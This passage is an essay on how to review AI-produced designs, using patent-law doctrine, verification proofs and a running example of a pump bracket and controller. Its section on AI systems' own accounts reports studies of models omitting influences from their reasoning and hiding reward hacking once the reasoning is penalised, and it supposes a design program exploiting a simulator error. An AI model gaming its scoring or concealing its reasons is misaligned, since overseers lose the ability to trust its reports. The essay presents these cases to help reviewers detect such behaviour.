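Masur and Ouellette's test works well for designs that change after approval. The reviewer would ask whether a competent engineer, given the original file and full details of the new part, could predict that the design will still work. If the maintenance team replaces the pump with another manufacturer's pump of the same weight, speed and mounting, a short calculation should be enough. If they want to use a new alloy with unknown fatigue behaviour, they need new tests. The *Entresto* approach would be dangerous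 here, because a broad word in the original approval could cover a version that nobody had examined.

Combining two approved designs can be just as risky. Suppose one reviewer approved the bracket for the 20-kilogram pump running at a constant 50 turns a second, and another approved the neural-network controller after testing it on a pump bolted to a concrete floor. The controller saves energy by slowing the pump when the machine is cool. If the pump settles at 35 turns a second, it will shake the bracket at its natural frequency, and the struts may crack even though neither reviewer made a mistake. The bracket's file should state that it assumes a constant speed, so that whoever installs the controller knows to check the bracket at other speeds.

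Approvals can also change over time, which patents mostly can't. Freilich (2015), in *The Uninformed Topography of Patent Scope*, points out that the Patent Office sets a patent's scope when it grants the patent, many years before the information needed to set it well arrives. Novartis's patent claim for Entresto, for example, covered the drug combination from the start. The FDA first approved the drug in 2015 for one type of heart failure, then added children in 2019 and another type of heart failure in 2021. A rule for AI-produced designs should work more like the FDA's approvals, starting with a narrow range of uses and widening it as evidence comes in.

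The approved range should also be able to shrink. If a bracket cracks after two years in a vibration range that the reviewer had approved, she has to withdraw that part of the approval, even if her decision was reasonable at the time. In patent law, by contrast, the Federal Circuit had good reasons to stop later discoveries from invalidating a patent, because an inventor can't disclose what nobody knows.

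### Conditions nobody chose

A patent owner decides how much to claim. If Amgen had claimed only its 26 antibodies, its patents would not have covered any others. But nobody chooses all the conditions a design will face in use. Even if a design is approved only for pumps of 16 to 20 kilograms, a technician may fit a 25-kilogram pump when the right one is out of stock, or a heatwave may warm the coolant beyond any temperature in the training data.

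The developer therefore shouldn't be able to avoid difficult tests by asking for a narrow range. The records used to train the controller included only three hours with the coolant above 60°C, so its developer might request approval only up to 60°C. If the coolant at its plant gets hotter than that every August, the approval is useless at best. The reviewer should set the minimum range herself, based on site records and the mistakes people are likely to make, and let the developer request a wider one.

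Some conditions will still fall outside the range she sets, so the file has to cover what happens then. For the controller, a separate temperature switch could take over above 60°C and run the pump at a fixed safe speed. The bracket can't detect a pump that is too heavy, but its designer could space the bolt holes so that the heavier model doesn't fit.

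## Requiring evidence that the design works

A developer who wants the bracket approved for pumps of 16 to 20 kilograms is claiming that it will hold them. Patent applicants likewise claim that their inventions work, and American examiners usually accept this without evidence. European and Japanese examiners require evidence for some inventions, and the Japanese rules deal directly with predictions made by AI.

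### Experiments that nobody ran

One US patent describes a fictional patient, a 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer whose tumour shrinks after he takes a plant extract for three years. Freilich (2019), in *Prophetic Patents*, quotes the passage and adds that real experiments have found the compound extremely toxic. The patent broke no rule by including the fictional patient.

A prophetic example in a patent application describes an experiment that the applicant has not carried out and gives its predicted results. The USPTO's *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021) says that these examples describe "simulated or predicted results", which would include the output of an AI model. Applicants can use them to meet both the enablement and the written description tests without guaranteeing that the experiment would work.

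The main restriction is that applicants should write predictions in the present or future tense and use the past tense only for work that somebody has done. Knowingly stating that an experiment took place when it did not is fraud. The office recommends labelling predictions as prophetic but doesn't require it.

Freilich used the tense rule to count prophetic examples. Her software sorted 12.3 million examples, from 2.2 million chemistry and biology patents and applications, by verb tense. At least 17% of the examples in granted patents were prophetic. Among patents with a separate section of examples, 24% mixed prophetic and real ones, and another 6% had only prophetic ones. A patent agent checked 100 examples by hand and found that the software had missed six prophetic examples and wrongly flagged three real ones, so the true share may be a little higher.

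Many of these predictions are precise. In a sample of 1,000 prophetic examples, 41% included detailed results, usually numbers. *Science Fiction* (Freilich and Ouellette, 2019) reprints one that yields 1.8 grams of a compound melting at 183 to 184°C. The example is in the present tense, which suggests that nobody had made the compound, but a chemist may have made it and the person drafting the patent chose the wrong tense. Readers can't tell which happened, and this is a good argument for labeling predictions.

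Scientists seem not to know the rule. Freilich took 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples and looked at how a scientific publication cited each one. In 99 cases, nothing in the citation showed that the experiments were imaginary. This doesn't prove that all 99 authors were misled, since some may have cited the patent for its idea rather than its results.

Nobody has measured how often the predictions are right. Freilich's evidence that many are wrong is indirect. For example, owners are more likely to abandon patents with more prophetic examples, but they could have commercial reasons. Her evidence that examiners don't check the predictions is stronger. She read the files of 100 patents that had only prophetic examples and that examiners had at first rejected for lack of enablement or usefulness. The examiners had not discussed the prophetic examples in any of the files.

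Small companies, universities and other small applicants wrote only 13% of the prophetic examples in Freilich's data, although the usual defence of such examples is that they let small companies file before they can afford experiments. Freilich and Ouellette interviewed 26 patent drafters. Those who used prophetic examples agreed that a clearly labelled prediction would give their clients just as strong a patent. Several saw an advantage in the current practice because potential investors might not notice which experiments were real.

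### A patent lost to an untested application

A prophetic example can also invalidate someone else's patent. A patent claim is invalid if an earlier publication disclosed the invention and enabled skilled readers to make it, which lawyers call anticipation. In June 2025, the Federal Circuit decided *Agilent Technologies, Inc. v. Synthego Corp.*, which concerned an earlier publication whose authors had apparently never tried what they described.

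The CRISPR system edits genes using a guide RNA, which leads a cutting protein to the right place in the DNA. Guide RNAs break down easily, and Agilent patented chemically modified ones that last longer and still work. Its competitor Synthego pointed to an application that Pioneer Hi-Bred had filed about three months before Agilent and later abandoned. That application listed particular modified sequences, but the examples containing them seemed to be prophetic, meaning that they described experiments that had not been carried out.

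The Patent Office's appeal board found all of Agilent's claims unpatentable, and the Federal Circuit agreed, saying that courts presume an earlier publication to be enabling. The publication doesn't have to prove that the invention works, and it only has to teach one version that falls within the later claim. Agilent objected that Pioneer's text covered "over a quadrillion quadrillion" combinations and compared it to the patents in *Amgen*. The court replied that *Amgen* was about how much an inventor must teach in exchange for a monopoly, which someone who merely published first isn't asking for.

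On these facts, the decision is easier to defend than the rule. Chemists had used the same modifications for decades to protect RNA in other systems. Agilent had tested about 250 modified guides, and only seven failed to cut DNA, according to Synthego's *Brief in Opposition* (2026). The board considered this persuasive evidence that the field was predictable. But a reader couldn't have learned Agilent's 97% success rate from Pioneer's application, which had no test data on the sequences at issue.

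In asking the Supreme Court to take the case, Agilent imagined someone using AI to list every compound that chemists can make and that any researcher has considered as a cancer cure. Publishing the list would be easy, and a company that later spent a fortune testing one of those compounds could lose its patent on it. Crouch raises a similar worry in *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Prior-Art Enablement*. He expects AI to fill the record with plausible disclosures that have little basis in reality, from which challengers can later pick out the ones that turned out to work.

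The petition probably exaggerates. The Federal Circuit distinguished Pioneer's application from an earlier patent that had failed to teach a treatment because it only named hundreds or thousands of compounds and gave general advice on dosage. A bare list of compounds might therefore not block a patent on using one of them against cancer, though a patent on the compound itself would be more vulnerable.

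Synthego answered that its case had nothing to do with AI. It also argued that the presumption has little effect because a patent owner can overcome it with any non-frivolous argument, and the challenger must then prove that the publication was enabling. It pointed out that Agilent had accepted in the lower court that an earlier publication can be enabling without test data. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 30, 2026, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Agilent Technologies, Inc. v. Synthego Corp*. The denial left the rule in place but did not endorse it.

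A presumption like this can work in a dispute between two companies, since the patent owner usually knows the technology well enough to challenge the older document. A safety reviewer has no such advantage, because the developer holds nearly all the data about the pump bracket. If the law presumed that the bracket works, the reviewer would have to prove that it doesn't.

### When Europe wants proof

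European patent law is stricter about medicines. In decision G 2/21 (2023), the Enlarged Board of Appeal, the European Patent Office's highest judicial body, said that the application as filed must contain proof of a claimed therapeutic effect, in particular if a skilled reader wouldn't find the effect credible without experimental data. Data published later cannot make up for missing proof.

The European Patent Office's *Evidence of therapeutic effect* explains that later boards have not read "proof" to mean a clinical trial. An applicant without experimental results can show that the compound acts directly on a metabolic mechanism specifically involved in the disease. Experts must already know of that mechanism, or the application must demonstrate it.

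This still excludes guesses. In T 25/20 the patent owner claimed the drug cyclobenzaprine as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The owner had no experimental data and argued from the drug's known ability to treat sleep problems in people with other conditions. The board found this insufficient because there were well-founded doubts about how the drug was supposed to work. In T 294/20 another board said the burden is on the applicant, who can't meet it by pointing out that nobody has disproved the effect.

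Later data still matter if the application already had something credible in it. They helped the owner of a patent on cariprazine, a schizophrenia drug, whose application contained relevant experiments (T 867/23). Later data can also count against a patent, as in T 816/22. That patent reported a small pilot study of a treatment for kidney transplant rejection, and the board was willing to assume that the study had made the treatment credible. But a larger trial then found no effect, and the board held the disclosure insufficient.

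None of this would help with the bracket, because G 2/21 covers therapeutic effects. In T 2037/22, a case about a plastic resin, a board refused to extend G 2/21 to other technical effects.

### Three Japanese examples

The Japan Patent Office's *Case Examples pertinent to AI-related technology* uses hypothetical applications to show examiners what to do when an applicant claims a product because an AI model predicts that it will have some useful property. The application must normally report a test of a product that somebody actually made. A prediction could replace the test if the application or another document has verified the model's accuracy, or if experts in the field already accepted such predictions as a substitute when the applicant filed.

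One of these is for a method of estimating how often a substance causes allergic reactions. A laboratory adds the substance to human cells, and a model estimates the rate from how the cells change shape. The applicant trained the model on three measurements of shape and on known rates of contact dermatitis, a skin allergy, then tested it on substances outside the training data and compared the estimates with the known rates.

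The office accepts a claim limited to those three measurements and that one allergy, because the predictions were compared with known answers. A prediction alone would not have been enough, even though the invention is a method of predicting. The office rejects a broader claim to any change of shape and any allergic reaction, because different allergies involve different cells and antibodies. A similar comparison for another allergy could support a claim to that one too.

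The second application is for a fast-setting glue that should reach at least 30% of its one-day strength within five minutes. A neural network trained on existing glues predicted that a mixture with small amounts of two compounds would do this. Nobody made the glue or checked how accurate the network was.

The network's prediction does not meet the requirement for evidence that the glue works. The applicant could have met it by mixing the glue and measuring its strength before filing, or by showing that the network's predictions were reliable for similar glues. A single batch might not have been enough, since the claim allows anywhere from 0.08% to 3.2% of one compound, a fortyfold range.

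The third application concerns fluorescent compounds that emit light at a wavelength between 540 and 560 nanometres and keep glowing for 5 to 20 microseconds. A trained model proposed two new structures, A and B. The applicant made A and found that it emitted at 545 nanometres and glowed for 12 microseconds, both within the target ranges. The applicant argued that this verified the model, so the office should accept B and every other compound with these properties.

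The office accepts only A. B doesn't resemble A or any other known compound, and the success with A doesn't show that the model is accurate in general. By the same calculation as for the controller's 26 trials, one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95%, with 95% confidence. The applicant needed to make B and measure it. Good evidence of the model's accuracy might have replaced the measurement, but the application also didn't explain how to make B, and validating the model wouldn't have fixed that.

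For both the glue and compound B, experiments after the filing date come too late, even if they prove the model right.

### What to demand before deployment

A deployment rule could adopt the Japanese test and add that a prediction counts only if someone has checked the same method against measurements of similar designs. A program that has been right about two hundred ordinary brackets may be wrong about one with an unusual, coral-like shape.

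The required evidence would then depend on the claim:

| What the developer claims | What the file needs before approval |
|---|---|
| The bracket is stiff enough, by a wide margin | A calculation, with a record of how accurate such calculations have been for similar parts |
| The bracket survives years of vibration | Fatigue tests on printed copies, because small flaws in the metal matter |
| A new molecule blocks an enzyme | A laboratory measurement on that molecule |
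| The pump lasts thirty years | Accelerated wear tests, a prediction labelled as such, and dates for inspections |
| The controller's software never breaks a stated rule | Tests, or a machine-checked proof if the rule is precise enough |

The margin between the predicted value and the required one matters as much as the accuracy of the method. Suppose the developer has measured 40 similar brackets, and none was more than 8% less stiff than the program predicted. The new bracket needs a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per millimetre. If the program predicts 1,300, an 8% error still leaves 1,196, and the reviewer could reasonably accept the prediction. If it predicts 1,050, the same error leaves 966, which is below the requirement, so somebody should print the bracket and measure it.

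Even the wide margin is not a guarantee, because forty comparisons with no error above 8% show, with 95% confidence, only that at most about 7% of such brackets would have a larger error. That may be good enough if a soft bracket would only be noisy. But if a soft bracket could let the pump fall on someone, the reviewer should ask for a measurement anyway, which costs little for a part this size.

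The developer should carry the burden of proof throughout, so a reviewer shouldn't have to show that a prediction is wrong before she can ask for a test. Because an overcautious reviewer could keep asking for one more test, the rule should require her to say in advance which result would satisfy her.

Patent law's ban on late evidence should not apply to a safety file, which stays open to new results. The applicant with the untested glue could mix a batch next week and add the measurements. Freilich proposes a limited version of this for patents, giving inventors a grace period after filing to replace predictions with real results. Approval of a bracket, though, should wait until the tests are done, because people would be standing under the pump during any grace period. The thirty-year claim has to be an exception, since nobody can test it in time.

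The file should keep the old prediction next to the new measurement. After a few dozen designs, these pairs would show how far to trust the developer's software. The file should also include unfavourable results that arrive after approval, such as those from the larger trial of the kidney treatment.

Each result in the file also needs a label showing whether it was measured, calculated or generated by an AI model. Verb tense isn't a good enough signal, especially when a language model drafts the text, because it can write "the bracket survived ten million cycles" about a test that never happened. Any result labelled as measured should come with the raw data, the date and the name of the laboratory.

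### Proofs that a computer can check

Designers of software and digital circuits can offer a machine-checked proof, a kind of evidence that isn't available for brackets or molecules. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the design meets a specification, written so that another program can verify every step. This checker can be small and simple even if the proof is very long. The reviewer doesn't have to understand the proof or trust the AI system that wrote it, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

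Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, gave an example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). A colleague had the AI model Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean. Claude also proved that compressing data and then decompressing it always gives back the original. The proof covers every file up to a stated size, while ordinary tests cover only the files they try, even if they try millions. People can rely on the proof without understanding how the compression works.

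People still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. A "compressor" that does nothing would also give back the original data, so this theorem alone doesn't show that the program makes files smaller. Proofs also cover only the parts that somebody chose to prove, and they assume that everything the program runs on works. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan later tested the new library with many malformed files. He found a fault in the code that opens archives, which the proofs did not cover, and another in the software that runs Lean programs.

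A similar method works for the neural network in the pump controller. If one unit in the network doubles one sensor reading and subtracts another, and both readings are between 0 and 1, the result must be between −1 and 2. A verification program calculates such ranges through every layer, ending with a range that must contain the pump's speed. If that entire range is above the minimum safe speed, no permitted combination of readings can make the pump run too slowly. If the range includes speeds both above and below the minimum, the program divides the ranges of readings into smaller ones and repeats the calculation for each.

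This is stronger than testing ten values for each sensor because it also covers everything between those values. The reviewer can use the result without knowing why the network slows the pump when two particular readings rise together.

But the proof covers only how the controller responds to readings, not whether the readings are accurate or the pump works properly. If a faulty thermometer reports 40°C when the coolant is at 70°C, or a worn impeller moves half as much coolant as it should, the machine may overheat even though the controller meets its specification. Engineers have to judge how likely such faults are, and test the sensors and the pump.

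The people writing the specification also have to think of the right rules. A controller that provably never runs the pump below 20 turns a second may still settle at 35, the speed that shakes the bracket at its natural frequency. The proof would exclude that speed only if somebody who knew about the bracket had forbidden it in the specification.

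## Requiring an explanation of why the design works

An explanation of how a design works helps people write the right specification and choose the right tests, but patent law has never required such an explanation. This is the main gap between what a patent must disclose and what makes a design legible.

### A carriage tyre and an udder ointment

The classic statement of the rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Diamond Rubber Company of New York v. Consolidated Rubber Tire Company* (1911). In 1896, Arthur Grant had patented a solid rubber carriage tyre held in a flared metal channel by two wires, without cement. The patent's owner argued that a blow from the side could tip the tyre slightly out of its seat, after which it slipped back by itself, and that cemented tyres wore out quickly because they couldn't do this. The Diamond Rubber Company, which was using Grant's design, called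 the movement a myth and added that the patent didn't mention tipping and that Grant hadn't known about it.

The Court found that the tyre did tip and held that it didn't matter whether Grant knew this. An inventor may be "baldly empirical" and need not understand the science behind his invention. He only has to describe it clearly enough for skilled people to use it, without leaving them "a puzzle for invention or experiment to solve".

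The justices doubted that Grant could have built a successful device without understanding how it worked. That was a reasonable assumption about inventors in 1911, but it doesn't hold for an engineer who entered bolt positions and got back a coral-shaped bracket from an AI.

The Federal Circuit's *In Re Joyce A. Cortright* (1999) applied the rule to Joyce Cortright's patent application for a baldness treatment, which consisted of rubbing Bag Balm, an ointment for softening cows' udders, into the scalp. The examiner wanted clinical evidence because experts generally considered baldness incurable. The Patent Office's appeal board dropped that demand but still rejected the application, because it read "restore hair growth" as a promise of a full head of hair and Cortright had reported more modest results, including "fuzz".

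The court allowed her main claim. The Patent Office had already granted about a hundred patents on baldness treatments, and the court saw no reason to read hers as promising a complete cure. She had told readers to apply about a teaspoon a day and expect results in about a month, which was enough for them to use the invention. The board had been wrong to suggest that she had to prove what made the hair grow.

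Cortright's other claim, for using the ointment to offset a hormonal effect at the papilla, the base of the hair follicle, failed. She had written only that she "surmises" the active ingredient reaches the papilla, and nobody had observed this. She could have left the explanation out of her patent, but she had to support it once she claimed it.

### Why patent law leaves it out

The usual justification for not requiring inventors to explain why an invention works is that the public benefits from early disclosure. As Seymore explains, US patents now go to the first inventor to file, so inventors apply as soon as they can. If they had to work out the mechanism first, they would file later or keep the invention secret.

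Patent law doesn't reward later explanations either. Under *DeForest Radio Co. v. Gen. Elec. Co.*, a 1931 U.S. Supreme Court decision about high-vacuum tubes, a scientific explanation of a known device is not patentable. Someone who discovers why a rival's product works therefore can't patent the explanation.

The early-disclosure argument is weaker for a deployment rule, because the file goes to a reviewer and developers aren't racing to a patent office. But if developers had to explain every design before using it, patients might still wait years for a drug that already works. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much an explanation adds to what tests can establish.

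### Seymore's offer to inventors

Seymore would keep the existing rule and add an optional second tier. An inventor who only teaches how to make and use the invention would still get a patent. One who also provides a mechanistic disclosure, which describes how and why the invention works, would find it easier to get broader claims.

He has in mind what he calls opaque inventions. A transparent invention is one that skilled people can make, use and understand from seeing it. His example is the paper clip. Anyone can see that the bent wire pushes back, and the formula is in physics textbooks. Bag Balm is opaque because a chemist can't work out from the product or its recipe why hair would grow. The bracket is in between. The physics of metal struts is in textbooks, but an engineer can't see from the shape what each strut is for. Radio chips with unfamiliar layouts raise the same difficulty.

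If nobody knows why a design works, it is hard to copy safely even with complete instructions. Seymore's *Uninformative Patents* describes a hypothetical inventor who reverses diabetes with a mixture of green coffee extract and ginger oil. The mixture contains more than 180 compounds, and the inventor doesn't know which of them matter. The patent would be valid. But if a factory later bought its coffee from another region, nobody could tell whether the change was trivial or had removed a compound that matters.

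Seymore uses stomach ulcers to show how an explanation could justify a broader claim. Suppose an inventor finds that penicillin cures ulcers but doesn't know why. She can probably patent only treatment with penicillin itself. If she then discovers that a bacterium is involved, and that penicillin stops it from building its cell wall, skilled readers have a reason to expect penicillin's close chemical relatives to work too. Seymore thinks the inventor could then claim that whole group, and perhaps part of a wider family with thousands of members.

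Requiring an explanation works only if the explanation lets readers predict which variants will succeed. Amgen knew how its antibodies lowered cholesterol but lost its broad patent claims because nobody could use that knowledge to predict which amino acid sequences would bind to the right spot. The ulcer example has a milder version of the same problem. Some penicillins break down in stomach acid, so a drug that kills the bacterium in a dish may never reach it in a patient.

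With that condition, the trade suits a deployment rule well. The developer of the bracket could get approval for untested pumps between 16 and 20 kilograms because a formula predicted how they would vibrate. Developers should get a wider approved range if their explanation supports such predictions, and not otherwise.

Seymore concedes that some inventions remain unexplained despite serious effort, and that inventors may prefer not to investigate, since finding out how a drug works could reveal that it is unsafe and endanger its approval. He accepts this because his scheme is voluntary, but a safety reviewer can't, because she is looking for hidden dangers. A deployment rule could separate the two problems by requiring developers to disclose everything they know about how a design works, including unfavorable findings, without requiring them to discover the mechanism.

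Seymore also admits that some explanations will be wrong. Owners can correct honest mistakes after the patent issues, and an inventor who makes up a mechanism to get broader claims could lose the right to enforce the patent. He expects examiners to know their fields well enough to spot implausible mechanisms, although they have only 8 to 25 hours for each application. That expectation was optimistic in 2019 and is more so now that language models can write a plausible explanation for almost anything.

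Ebrahim (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Inventions and Patent Disclosure*, argues that AI in particular calls for fuller disclosure. He worries that examiners can't easily explain how an AI system reached its result, and may not even know that an inventor used one. His main proposal is to require inventors to deposit data. That would help someone reviewing the pump controller, whose behaviour comes from its training data, but it would be little help with the bracket, because a reviewer couldn't learn what the seventh strut does from the data behind the design program. Ebrahim is mainly concerned with how the AI system arrived at an invention, but for a finished object it is more useful to ask, as Seymore does, why the invention works.

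### A circuit that worked on one chip

The best-known example of a design that passed its tests for unknown reasons is 30 years old. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, describes a circuit evolved on a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. The circuit could use 100 cells and had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. A program generated random wirings, tried each one on the real chip, then recombined and slightly altered the best to make the next generation. After a few thousand generations, it had produced a circuit that separated the tones perfectly.

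An engineer would normally have used a clock to time the waves, but this circuit had none. Thompson looked for the cells that mattered by holding cells at a constant value and watching the output. A few were necessary even though no wiring led from them to the output, apparently because they influenced their neighbours through some physical side effect in the silicon. The same wiring performed less well in another area of the chip and did not work reliably on other chips of the same model. He could vouch for the circuit only across the temperature range of about 10°C in which it had evolved.

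Thompson's circuit would have passed the description test, since a short file of settings specified every connection. It would also have passed any number of functional tests on the original chip. Rebuilding it on a second chip could have exposed the problem without any explanation of why the circuit worked, but a team using the same cool laboratory and chips from the same batch might have seen nothing wrong. Someone who knew that the circuit relied on tiny physical effects would have thought to vary the temperature, the power supply and the batch of chips.

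Thompson's later remedy supports this. He evolved new circuits on several chips at once, under different conditions, so that a circuit that worked on only one chip would score badly. The new circuits were much more robust, although nobody had fully explained them. The improvement came mostly from testing, but he needed some understanding of the first failure to decide which conditions to vary.

### Seventy years of unexplained aspirin

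The best argument against requiring explanations comes from medicine. Bayer patented aspirin in 1900, and people took it as a painkiller for more than 70 years before John Vane worked out its mechanism. Doctors first used acetaminophen (paracetamol) in 1894, and researchers still had no agreed explanation of how it works when Seymore wrote. A rule that kept both drugs off the market until someone explained them would have left many people in pain that the drugs could have relieved.

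These drugs had advantages that most new designs lack. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, and most people take it in similar doses for similar complaints. Many millions of patients have used it, so doctors had a chance to notice even fairly rare side effects. A new bracket has no such record, and if it holds up a pump in only three factories, it may never acquire one. Citing these two drugs as a reason to do without explanations also ignores the other unexplained medicines that doctors abandoned after they harmed people.

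Vane's discovery was still useful. Experience had already shown that aspirin relieved pain, but knowing how it worked helped researchers work out what else it might do. The discovery led to much new research on the drug, including its use to prevent heart disease and strokes.

So reviewers should require an explanation only when the conditions of use are too varied to test properly, or when other people will have to modify the design. Otherwise, good test results should be enough. The bracket would need an explanation if maintenance engineers are likely to cut away a strut to make room for a cable.

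### Whether to believe an AI system's own account

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the AI system that made the design. Its answer could correctly explain how the bracket works without correctly describing how the system arrived at it. For the most part, the reviewer only needs the explanation of the bracket to be correct. If the seventh strut stops the bracket from twisting, it does so regardless of what the system was computing when it placed the strut.

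The system's actual reasons matter when it has taken a shortcut. Suppose the simulation software overestimates the strength of very thin struts. Through trial and error, the design program will settle on thin struts because they score well. A fluent explanation of how they save weight would be true, but it would omit what the reviewer most needs to know, which is that the program chose them because the simulation overestimates their strength.

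Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. Models answered questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are long out of date, but training can still produce the same kind of omission.

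Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training signal penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, became 61% less frequent. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training signal did not take the reasoning into account, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

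Someone who monitored that run by searching for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least its second such accident. The post argues that this makes the model's reasoning a much less reliable guide to whether it intends to misbehave. The accident doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, but a reviewer can't detect this kind of training by reading an explanation, so the design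 file should state whether the developer ever rewarded or penalised the system for what it wrote in its reasoning.

The approval process could create the same pressure. If reviewers reject every file that discloses a shortcut, developers will come to prefer systems that don't disclose shortcuts. A reviewer who learns that the program exploited a simulator error should ask for a physical test of the thin struts, but should not count the disclosure against the file.

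A reviewer can also check for shortcuts without relying on the system's explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests coding agents on tasks with built-in shortcuts, and a program automatically detects which agents take them. She could similarly give the design program a simulator with a deliberate error, such as one that makes struts of exactly 3 millimetres look twice as strong as they are. If the new brackets are full of 3-millimetre struts and the program explains them only as an elegant design choice, she has reason to distrust its explanations.

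### Making the explanation predict something

The most direct way to check an explanation is to derive a prediction from it and run a test that nobody has run before. Suppose the developer says that the seventh strut carries almost no weight but supplies about 35% of the bracket's stiffness against twisting. With the strut, the bracket and pump twist back and forth at a natural frequency of 62 cycles a second. Natural frequency varies with the square root of stiffness, so without the strut it should fall to 62 × √0.65, or about 50. The motor also turns 50 times a second, so the bracket would then shake badly.

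The reviewer can print a copy without the strut, bolt on the pump, leave the motor off and tap the assembly with a hammer while a sensor records the vibration. If the frequency is near 50, the explanation has passed a serious test, and the maintenance engineer knows not to cut the strut away. If it stays near 62, the strut is probably left over from the optimisation, at least for twisting.

The prediction has to be precise enough that a test could show it to be wrong. "The strut improves dynamic performance" fits almost any result. If the frequency could plausibly have been anywhere between 40 and 62, a guess would come within one cycle of the right answer about one time in 11. Three unrelated predictions that precise would all be right by luck only about once in 1,300 attempts.

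The prediction also has to come from the explanation. The developer's software can calculate the altered bracket's frequency directly from the computer model, and would get it right even if the explanation were nonsense. The reviewer should therefore give the explanation to an engineer who doesn't have the software and ask them to predict the frequency by hand. If the engineer can't, the explanation contributes nothing to the prediction.

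Even correct predictions can support a wrong explanation. For decades, doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid brought on by stress or diet. This theory predicted that acid-reducing drugs would help, and they did. But experts who believed it dismissed antibiotics as a treatment, although a successful treatment with penicillin was reported in 1951. They did not agree that a bacterium was a cause until 1994. Giving patients antibiotics could settle the matter because the two theories predicted different results, whereas more trials of acid-reducing drugs could not, since both theories allowed for some improvement.

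A reviewer should look for the same kind of test. If the seventh strut might work either by stiffening the bracket or by adding weight in a useful place, removing it may not show which, because the frequency could change in both cases. She could instead replace the strut with a small lump of metal of the same mass, which adds the weight but not the stiffness.

Sometimes no explanation will pass these tests, or the developer won't have one. The file should then list the reason as unknown, which is safer than an invented reason that a maintenance engineer might rely on. The drawing of the bracket, for example, would have a note next to the seventh strut reading "purpose unknown, do not remove." The reviewer can still approve the design for the exact version and use that the evidence supports, much as the court did with Cortright's ointment.

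## Choosing the reader and testing whether experts catch errors

The test results and explanations in a design file protect people only if somebody reads them and notices what is wrong. Patent law judges a disclosure by an imaginary skilled person, who never gets tired or runs short of time. In *In re Winslow* (1966), a US appeals court pictured an inventor in his workshop with all the earlier patents and papers hanging on the walls around him. This is good enough for a court, which only has to decide what such a person would have understood. But a real person has to read the bracket's file in a limited number of hours, and may miss a mistake deep in it.

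### How courts choose the skilled person

Under the US statute, which Seymore quotes, the reader must be skilled in the art to which the invention belongs "or with which it is most nearly connected". Courts decide the reader's level of skill case by case. They consider how educated the inventors and other people in the field are, what problems the field faces, how people solved them before, how quickly the field moves and how sophisticated its technology is.

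The choice of reader can decide a case. The patent in *Daiichi Sankyo v. Apotex* (2007) covered treating ear infections with antibiotic ear drops. The trial judge took the skilled person to be a paediatrician or general practitioner and upheld the patent. The Federal Circuit noted that the inventors were specialists in drugs and ear treatments, and took the skilled person to be a specialist too. It found that the treatment would have been obvious to a specialist and held the patent invalid.

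A safety rule would need both readers. The general practitioner has to be able to use the drops correctly, but it takes a specialist to judge whether they could damage a patient's hearing. Likewise, the maintenance engineer who will work from the bracket's file has to understand it, even if he couldn't have checked the vibration calculations.

The skilled person can also be a team. Under *In re Naquin* (1968), a US specification for an invention that involves several fields is sufficient if specialists in each field can carry out their own part. The European Patent Office's guidelines allow for a research or production team. In *Schlumberger v. Electromagnetic Geoservices* (2010), the English Court of Appeal said that the team which carries out an invention can be broader than the one used to judge whether it was obvious, because bringing two fields together may have been the inventive step.

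AI systems combine fields easily, so their designs will usually need a team of reviewers. Letting each specialist read only their own part, as *Naquin* allows, would be risky because the team might not notice that the bracket and the variable-speed controller don't work together. At least one reviewer should have to read the whole file.

### Disciplines, hours and tools

Whoever drafts the rule should choose the disciplines by listing the ways the design could fail. For the bracket, this means a structural engineer who understands vibration, someone who runs metal printers, and a maintenance engineer who knows that technicians sometimes fit a heavier pump. For the controller, it means a control engineer, a machine-learning engineer and a plant operator. Years of education are a poor substitute for experience with similar designs, since a structural engineer with a doctorate in bridges may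 never have seen a printed part crack.

If the rule asks only for "adequate" time, deadlines will determine how much time reviewers get. Patent examiners, who get 8 to 25 hours per application, illustrate the risk. Suppose the bracket's file is 300 pages long and a careful reader manages 20 pages an hour. Reading it once takes 15 hours, not counting the time needed to check the calculations. Requiring a fixed number of hours wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer can use a language model to turn 300 pages into 3,000 at almost no cost. The rule should therefore limit the length of the main document, or increase the hours with the length and charge the developer for them.

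Reviewers, like the rebuilding team, will want to use AI, but to find possible errors. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs in code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is one.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 experts assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One AI reviewer had opened a paper's code and found problems in the analysis. Commenting on another such finding, an expert said that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code. But some experts used an AI coding tool to check the AI reviewer's claims, and one who thought a criticism was correct admitted to not having read all the code.

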